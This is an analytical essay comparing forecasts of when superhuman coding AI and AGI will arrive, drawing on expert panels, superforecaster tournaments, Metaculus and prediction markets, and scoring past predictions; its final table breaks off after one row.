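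The timelines supplement to AI 2027 gives three forecasts of when the superhuman coder will arrive. Two come from Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and the third combines the views of three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. All the forecasters used a "benchmarks plus gaps" model, with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as the benchmark. They then adjusted the result for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy.

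| Forecaster | Median from the model | Median after adjustment | 80% interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

FutureSearch's final median was three years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's. Its 80% interval began in 2027, however, so it still gave a superhuman coder roughly a 10% chance of arriving by some point in that year.

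The model measures each gap between the benchmark and the job in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The table shows Lifland's and Jurkovic's median estimates, rounded.

| What AI still has to master | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Parallel projects and specialized skills | 2 | 3 | 4 |
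| Low cost and high speed | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Anything unforeseen | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 33 | 43 | 75 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master longer tasks slightly sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did. Its later date comes from the other rows, which add up to 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. The forecasters therefore disagreed mostly about the gaps that METR's trend doesn't measure. Lifland and Jurkovic admit they had much weaker data for most of those gaps.

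Schwarz explains FutureSearch's larger numbers by arguing that if a software project takes a person six months, researchers can hardly build an AI to do it and check its work in much less time. FutureSearch also expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic started from an estimate of fiftyfold. FutureSearch thought the most likely unforeseen problem was coordination, because a team of agents has to decide who does what and how to combine the results.

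In response to the six-month argument, Lifland said that long projects already contain many vague steps, so an AI that can finish them has learned much of what it needs. He also wrote that benchmark progress had repeatedly surprised him but had affected real work less than he expected. This smaller effect supports FutureSearch's position, and he allowed for it with a range of up to 45 months for this gap.

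A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the forecast from 2032 to 2031. Because a year had passed, this shortened the expected wait from about seven years to five. Part of the reason was that Anthropic's Mythos model had become a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, as Agent-1 does in the scenario. FutureSearch also cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which resembles the scenario's politics but provides little evidence about when AI will write code as well as the best engineers.

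### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, they forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how they went through four stages, revising their forecasts as they worked in teams. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments.

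The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for long-range questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This gives participants an incentive to think hard, but also to hide their view if they believe the other forecasters are wrong.

One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would say by a given year that AGI existed. Another was when "advanced AI" would exist, meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play.

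| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

Only a fraction of the participants answered these questions. About 30 superforecasters answered each one, but only five AI experts answered the first and nine the second, so the figures in the last column are close to anecdotal.

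Participants who expected AI sooner pointed to its rapid recent progress, the possibility that scaling would keep working, and the chance that a war would start an arms race. They also noted that people who had spent a lot of time on the question tended to give earlier dates. Others replied that these arguments put too much weight on the last few years, and that AGI would need new breakthroughs if scaling stopped working. Another argument for later dates was that we may live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

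The superforecasters' answers aren't very consistent. A straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2100 implies about a 42% chance by 2070, whereas in a survey soon after the tournament, they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. The survey question defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or transform the economy as much, and more superforecasters answered it. But in the same survey, 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it even odds by 2070. As in the AI Impacts surveys, answers about timing depended a lot on how the question was asked.

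These forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring how much superforecasters' views have changed since.

### How LEAP works

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and will run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The researchers chose prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, rather than selecting for forecasting skill. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

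Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The rest qualified by excelling on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

Roughly once a month, panelists get new questions and explain their answers in writing. For many questions, they give three numbers. Someone forecasting an AI's test score, for example, might give a 25% chance that it will be below 60, a 50% chance that it will be below 75 and a 75% chance that it will be below 90. This lets Murphy and colleagues measure separately how unsure each person is and how much people disagree, neither of which a median shows. In the first three surveys, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

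Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences in how the panel's computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists see AI. This counts against the idea that surveys produce late dates only because they include too many academics. But "industry" is a broad category, and the few hundred people closest to automated AI research could hold quite different views without changing its median.

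### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

LEAP's eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked directly about AGI. To count as AGI, an AI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The AI is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

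Because people could disagree about whether a system meets this definition, LEAP asked its panelists for the chance that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

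The headline over this result gave 2050 as the median forecast, without the assumption. To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 80%:

| By the year | Chance, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. The 2057 figure is the fairer one to compare with Lifland's median of 2031. If the probability also rises steadily between 2026 and 2039, the median expert gives AGI about an 8% chance by the end of 2031.

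Multiplying is exactly right for one person but only approximate for medians, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, assuming AGI before 2100 | By 2039 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Second | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Third | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

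Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 20%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 12.5%, and the average is about 26%. LEAP could calculate the true median from its individual answers. Without those answers, 20% by 2039 is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several points in either direction.

Some of the gap between the panelists' forecasts and AI 2027 comes from the definition of AGI. Under that definition, a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay AGI, and so can a company's decision not to sell its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 organizations, and in the scenario OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself. LEAP's panelists also have to allow for wars and regulation, whereas the AI 2027 supplement assumes no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from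 AI* (2026), on LEAP's ninth survey, reports that the median panelist gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such obstacles could plausibly add a few years, but they seem unlikely to add 20.

### Two decades after the eight-hour task

A better explanation comes from the same survey's question about METR's eight-hour software tasks. Superforecasters expected AI to complete them 80% of the time by 2028, experts by 2030, and the public by 2037. Superforecasters and experts therefore both expected about two decades to pass between that milestone and AGI.

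Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 250 hours, which is five doublings beyond eight hours. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, those doublings would take 18 months. Even after allowing for those 18 months, the superforecasters' estimates leave more than 17 years between automated coding and AGI, while AI 2027 goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months.

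Epoch AI points out that people can give late dates either because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly or because they think the scores are weak evidence of progress toward human-level AI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil. LEAP's superforecasters seem closer to Erdil, since they expected rapid progress on METR's tasks but not an early AGI.

AI 2027 gets through those two decades quickly because its AIs speed up AI research. Forecasters have tended to doubt that speedup. When METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI beat human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the median expert gave a 20.5% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. In the scenario, AI with roughly that ability makes algorithms improve many times faster.

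The forecasters answered more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, even though AI still couldn't make major contributions on its own. If that estimate is right, the chance of a threefold acceleration from much stronger AI should be higher than one in five. The forecasters may have thought mainly of limits that AI can't easily remove, such as the supply of chips. METR reports that they thought the growth of computing power was unlikely to accelerate much.

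LEAP's experts also expect modest economic effects even from very capable AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth survey, which asked panelists to imagine rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. In that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. In comments on a question about disease, many panelists wrote that poor health systems and poverty would limit the benefits of new treatments.

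Such obstacles matter much less inside an AI company than in hospitals or on farms. A forecaster could be right that AI will transform the economy slowly and still underestimate how fast it will transform AI research. The panel's late AGI date is therefore more convincing as a forecast for every occupation than as an argument against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which LEAP's AGI question didn't cover.

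The ninth and tenth surveys were about the risks and benefits of AI, and their published summaries give no new date for AGI. The tenth closed on July 7, so the dates of 2047 and 2050 don't reflect that autumn's news, including METR's assessment of Anthropic and AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids.

The panel's view of AI's importance has changed little. In its first and eighth surveys, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who took both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of participants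 stayed within one level of their first answer.

### The question about three scenarios

Critics have found one clear mistake in how the institute reported LEAP. The first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. According to the original report, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

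But LEAP had asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and most of the rest the moderate one, would answer 23%. So would a forecaster who sees a 23% chance that AI will advance so dramatically that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and otherwise expects no one to. Yet the first forecaster is sure that the rapid scenario will not be the most popular choice.

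The blogger titotal and other critics raised this with the Forecasting Research Institute, which changed the wording in both the report and its announcement. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge that AI's progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. Quoting 23% as the experts' probability of near-superhuman AI by 2030 repeats the original mistake.

The AGI question also refers to what panelists will think, but it avoids this problem because panelists estimate the probability that more than half will agree, which is a definite event. The later surveys avoid it too, because panelists assume a scenario instead of predicting votes for it.

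A second complaint was that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, so a forecaster who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents had complained of the opposite, that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. These opposite complaints suggest that panelists who gave the same answer may have had very different futures in mind. The critics' worry now looks misplaced for the software jobs. In early 2026, METR's central estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 12 hours, although real freelance jobs are messier than METR's tests.

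Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog post on LEAP's fifth survey left out nuance from the full report, and that superforecasters were not "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting. Good Judgment runs the site where some superforecasters qualified and argues for combining superforecasters with AI, so it has an interest in how people read that result. But the general complaint that the institute's short summaries omit important details is fair, since the AGI headline also left out an assumption.

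### How far a forecasting record carries

One argument for listening to superforecasters is that their skill lasts. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which people who did very well in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament continued to do well in later years, which luck can't explain. Most superforecasters also don't work in AI, so they have less reason than AI company staff to hope for a particular answer. In LEAP, they gave explanations of more than 100 words for 47% of their answers, compared with 25% for experts.

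Superforecasters built their record mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar warns that there is limited evidence that it extends to AI, distant dates or unprecedented events. Someone forecasting whether a president will leave office this year can look up how often presidents do, and learns within months whether the forecast was good. Forecasters of AGI have no past cases to look up and no quick feedback. Assuming that most things will stay as they are also works well in politics, but it produces late dates in a field where the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every few months.

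Results so far give no reason to trust superforecasters over experts on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters no more accurate overall than experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and Todd found that they underestimated AI's later progress more than experts did. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work almost everywhere else fail. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he notes that some experts see no anomaly.

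Superforecasters have also shortened their timelines considerably. In 2022 their median date for a system that could pass a Turing test and learn an Atari game was 2060, 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026 their median date for AGI, defined as a system that beats top professionals in every office job, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The 2047 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and without that assumption their median would be somewhere in the 2050s. But the 2026 milestone is so much harder that they must now expect the 2022 one decades earlier than they did before.

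Forecasters with excellent records also disagree with each other. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given 1% and 20.5%. ChatGPT had come out in between, and Samotsvety used a different definition, an AI that could pass a Turing test against a very capable person with access to experts. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between 1% and 31%. Lifland, whose 2025 median for AGI was 2031, has one of the best forecasting records of anyone in the debate, so a good record doesn't show whether his date or the panel's is closer. They disagree mostly about how much automated coding will speed up everything that comes after it, and no geopolitical tournament has tested that judgment.

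## Forecasting platforms, and the estimates compared on common milestones

Anyone can join a forecasting platform without an invitation or a tournament record. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, was November 2030. That is about 17 years before LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI. The two groups were answering different questions, which explains some but not all of the difference.

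### How Metaculus combines forecasts

When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each forecaster assigns probabilities to possible dates. The site averages everyone's latest forecasts, giving more weight to newer ones. The community median is the date by which the averaged forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the site also scores its users for accuracy, which encourages them to update their forecasts when news arrives.

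Under Metaculus's published formula, about √N of a question's N forecasters have to update to move the result substantially, or about 42 people for a question with 1,800 forecasters. The median can therefore change quickly in response to news, but a small group of very active users can also move it.

Not all of these users are superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* distinguishes the community forecast from the forecasts of the professionals Metaculus employs. In May 2026 the best AI systems were close to matching the community but far behind the professionals.

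### Two definitions of general AI

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI, and both require a single system that meets every criterion. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the easier standard. The harder question drops the word "weakly" and adds a robotics task. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria.

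| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes for human in a typed conversation, well enough to win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize contest | Passes for human for two hours with hostile judges, who can also send images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Scores 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Averages 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
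| Math or programming | Beats three-quarters of students on the SAT math section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Games or physical work | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware |

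Both lists are collections of tests that looked hard in 2020, and neither includes a job. AI has since become very good at most of the written tests, but the weaker question was still open in the second half of 2026. Companies have little reason to train a system on fewer than ten SAT exams and then publish its progress through the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so forecasters partly have to predict whether any company will try. In March 2025, one trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of that game and the single-system rule.

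### How the Metaculus dates moved

The forecasts made closest to AI 2027's publication in April 2025 have medians of mid-2030 for general AI and May 2027 for weakly general AI. The first comes from an undated forum post, probably from early 2025, which is summarized by the online reference site Longterm Wiki. The second is from July 2025. Metaculus pages from October 2025, June 2026 and later in 2026 give newer forecasts, and Longterm Wiki saved copies of the general AI question in February and March 2026.

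| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probably early 2025 | – | Mid-2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both medians moved later and then came back to within a few months of where they started. The latest forecasts are still very uncertain, with the middle half of the probability for general AI running from March 2028 to October 2036.

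Some of the movement in the median can be explained without a change of opinion. In July 2025 the community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by December 28 of that year, and it didn't arrive. If forecasters had removed that 25% and scaled up the remaining probabilities in proportion, the new median would have been the date at which their old forecast reached 62.5%, which is around the middle or end of 2028. The median in June 2026 was June 2028. So the community had probably not become more skeptical, even though its median was over a year later than before.

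### What the prediction markets are betting on

Prediction markets express a forecast as a price instead of an average. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed a price of 14 cents, implying about a 14% chance. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists Kalshi's April 2026 prices as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

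An announcement by OpenAI settles both companies' contracts. In AI 2027, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027 with a system well short of TED-AI, and a contract like these would pay out. It would pay nothing if a rival built AGI first, or if the company built AGI but didn't announce it. The prices are therefore partly forecasts of what OpenAI will say publicly. The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Such bets would make the price better at predicting the announcement, but not necessarily the technology.

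Not much money is involved either. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* shows $78,000 of trading by 504 people, with about $9,000 available to trade against. The 2025 version attracted $358,000. By comparison, The Information puts one week's bets on OpenAI's latest model at nearly $10 million.

Manifold uses play money, and any user can write a question and decide how it resolves. In February 2026, its question *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 5%, with 302 traders. In April, Kalshi's price for the same deadline was three times as high. The two markets have different traders and stakes, but the gap makes sense if traders think OpenAI might announce AGI before it exists.

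Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) is about the scenario itself, but it is very weak evidence about AI 2027. The market stood at 40% in August 2025. By June 2026 it had fallen to 8%, with 54 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by Richard Branman*. To resolve Yes, AI must be able to replace any software developer completely by January 2027, except in technical work specific to AI research, which is the work the scenario depends on most. AI 2027 places its superhuman coder in March 2027, so the market could resolve No with the scenario still on schedule. The price is also easy to move, since a single bet of ten play dollars raised it from 39% to 45%.

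### The estimates side by side

Comparing these dates with the others requires knowing what kind of date each one is. Longterm Wiki, summarizing a clarification by the AI 2027 authors, notes that *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* compared the authors' old modal years with their new medians, which made their change of mind look bigger than it was. The date of the forecast also matters. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* then presented the two-year-old forecast as news.

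The table gives medians where they exist, with the narrower milestones first.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | No catastrophe or deliberate slowdown |
| FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2033 | No catastrophe or deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | None stated |
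| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Someone must demonstrate it publicly |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI, with robotics | November 2030 | Someone must demonstrate it publicly |
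| Kalshi traders | April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | After 2029 (44% before 2030) | OpenAI decides what counts |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | 2028 | None stated |
| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | 2031 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | None given (35–65% before 2028) | Presumably no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | On sale, at no more than five times human cost; most panelists agree; assumes arrival before 2100 |
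| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Same | 2050 | Same |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Every task, including physical ones | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science |

Some predictions are too vague to include. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses one from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, which ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Each year's report includes grades for the previous predictions. The last ten received two hits, five partial hits and three misses, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Lee asks how anyone could grade "AGI 2027". The AI 2027 team thinks it will probably come true if AGI means a Superhuman AI Researcher, and gives it roughly even odds if AGI means TED-AI. Under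 LEAP's definition, the median expert's answers imply about a 2% chance.

### How many years a definition adds

The best way to see how much a milestone's definition affects its forecast date is to compare the dates that the same group gave for two milestones, because the group's other beliefs stay roughly the same.

| Group | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | Probably a year or less |
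| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI: September 2027 | General AI: November 2030 | 3 years |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2028 | AGI: 2047 | 19 years |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2030 | AGI: 2050 | 20 years |

The pairs of milestones aren't equally far apart in difficulty, but that alone can't explain such a wide range. A stricter definition adds months if automated researchers quickly solve the remaining problems, and decades if each profession needs its own data and slow engineering.

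Almost anyone would agree that some parts of LEAP's definition add delay, and that delay can be roughly estimated. One is the limit on cost. If the first AI that otherwise qualifies costs 500 times as much as a person, and prices fall tenfold a year as FutureSearch expected, getting down to five times takes two years. Another is the panel's vote, since even an expert who follows the field may want to see evidence from hospitals, courts and boardrooms first. Two years seems a generous allowance for that, since cheap AI that outperformed top professionals would be hard to miss. LEAP's word "every" probably matters most, since TED-AI has to master only "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

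If this stricter standard adds five years and none of these delays overlap, they total nine years. Subtracting them moves the superforecasters' 2047 to 2038 for something like TED-AI. If the authors' median for TED-AI is around 2028, the original gap was 19 years, and differences in definition account for almost half of it. The unexplained part is larger without LEAP's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

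### The disagreement that remains

The forecasters' estimates for coding milestones are fairly close. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder in mid-2028, and FutureSearch expected the superhuman coder in 2031.

They disagree much more about what comes next. Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is more than ten years later than AI 2027's dates but ten years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. His example suggests that doubts about AI speeding up its own research can justify a date around 2040. A forecaster probably needs further reasons to expect 2050 or later, such as missing data in other professions or what LEAP's definition requires.

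Metaculus users have also forecast the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Their median was 28 months in the second half of 2026, down from 33 in October 2025, and the middle half of the probability ran from eight months to almost ten years. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. The two forecasts start from different milestones, but the Metaculus community seems to give that pace or faster roughly a one-in-four chance.

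These answers don't fit together very well. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the same site's median for an AI that can assemble a model Ferrari. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it is odd to expect superintelligence before a machine that can assemble a model car, unless the obstacle is robotic dexterity.

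The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts for AGI are even harder to reconcile. Metaculus users gave general AI a 75% chance by October 2036, while the median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 15% chance of AGI by then. Metaculus's tests are easier to pass than LEAP's, since an AI could pass every exam and still do a lawyer's job badly. But they also include a robot, which LEAP's definition does not. Asking Metaculus users LEAP's exact question would help test how much the wording matters. If their median stayed in the early 2030s, the wording would explain little of the gap.

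### Weak rewards for being right about distant dates

A forecaster who gives the wrong date for AGI may not lose any points or money for decades. Early scores don't help much in judging these dates, because people who disagree widely about when AGI will arrive can expect similar progress next year. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

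Lost interest can also make long-term market prices less reliable. Suppose a contract pays out in ten years, the exchange pays no interest, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so a trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance should pay at most 34 cents for a Yes contract, and the same for a No. If Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 55, neither is worth buying. The price of Yes could be anywhere between 34 and 66 cents, and this trader would have no reason to correct it. An exchange that pays interest narrows this range, but few people want to lock up their savings for a decade.

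The reward for correctly predicting early AGI may also be worth less once AGI arrives. One trader in Manifold's AI 2027 market bet No and explained, "If Yes we are doomed therefore no." This makes sense as a betting strategy, though it is terrible reasoning for a forecast. Anyone who thinks AGI will bring catastrophe, or make everyone rich, has little use for a payout that arrives with it. This pushes prices down, so a low price for early AGI is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

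### Crowds that read the same forecasts

When accuracy earns so little, copying a respected forecaster is a sensible way to save effort. It also makes a crowd much less informative than its size suggests. If N forecasters make errors that have an average correlation of r with each other, their average is about as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With 1,800 people and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about ten.

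FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared how prominent forecasters had changed their AGI dates, using a common definition that, by its own account, fit some of their forecasts only loosely. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

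The forecasters could all have been reacting to the same news, such as the news about coding agents in early 2026, but they also read each other. In Manifold's market on which AI 2027 predictions will come true, a trader linked to the AI 2027 team's latest update and summarized what Kokotajlo and Lifland now believed. The description of Manifold's market on weak AGI included the Metaculus median. In March 2025, traders in that market gave a 29% chance of weak AGI by the end of the year, and in July the Metaculus community gave about 25%. Because the Manifold traders could see the Metaculus median, the close match may not be independent confirmation.

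The groups also overlap. Todd, who published a widely discussed case for AGI by 2030, joined LEAP's panel in August 2025. AI 2027 was one of the most prominent forecasts in the field, so many Metaculus users will have read it before entering their own dates. An early date on Metaculus is therefore not fully independent support for the scenario, especially if a few dozen active users can move the median.

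FutureSearch raised another problem with these shared movements. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next update, because anyone who expects to move earlier next month has a reason to move now. FutureSearch's author admitted having a fairly good idea which way the next update would go.

Copying would be easier to detect if platforms asked some users for a date before showing them the community's forecast. Comparing the two groups just after the AI 2027 authors' November 2026 update would be especially informative, because METR's assessment of Anthropic had come out only five days earlier. People who changed their forecasts because of the assessment should be able to say what it found, while those who followed the authors might know only that the authors had returned to a 2027 date.

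## How the forecasts made so far have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2031 or 2047 yet, but people on all sides made predictions for 2025 and 2026. Most underestimated what AI would be able to do, sometimes by years. Predictions of little change in the wider economy were more accurate.

### The Mathematical Olympiad and other questions from 2022

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

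The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
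| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability, though they also thought each one unlikely. All four results in the table depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so anyone who didn't expect that would have been wrong about all four, and these are not really separate mistakes.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore come partly from a general optimism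 about their own fields.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

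### LEAP's forecasts beside the outcomes

Todd, who sits on LEAP's panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. The table combines the outcomes he reported with LEAP's published medians and Epoch AI's revenue data.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% (experts) | About 40% |
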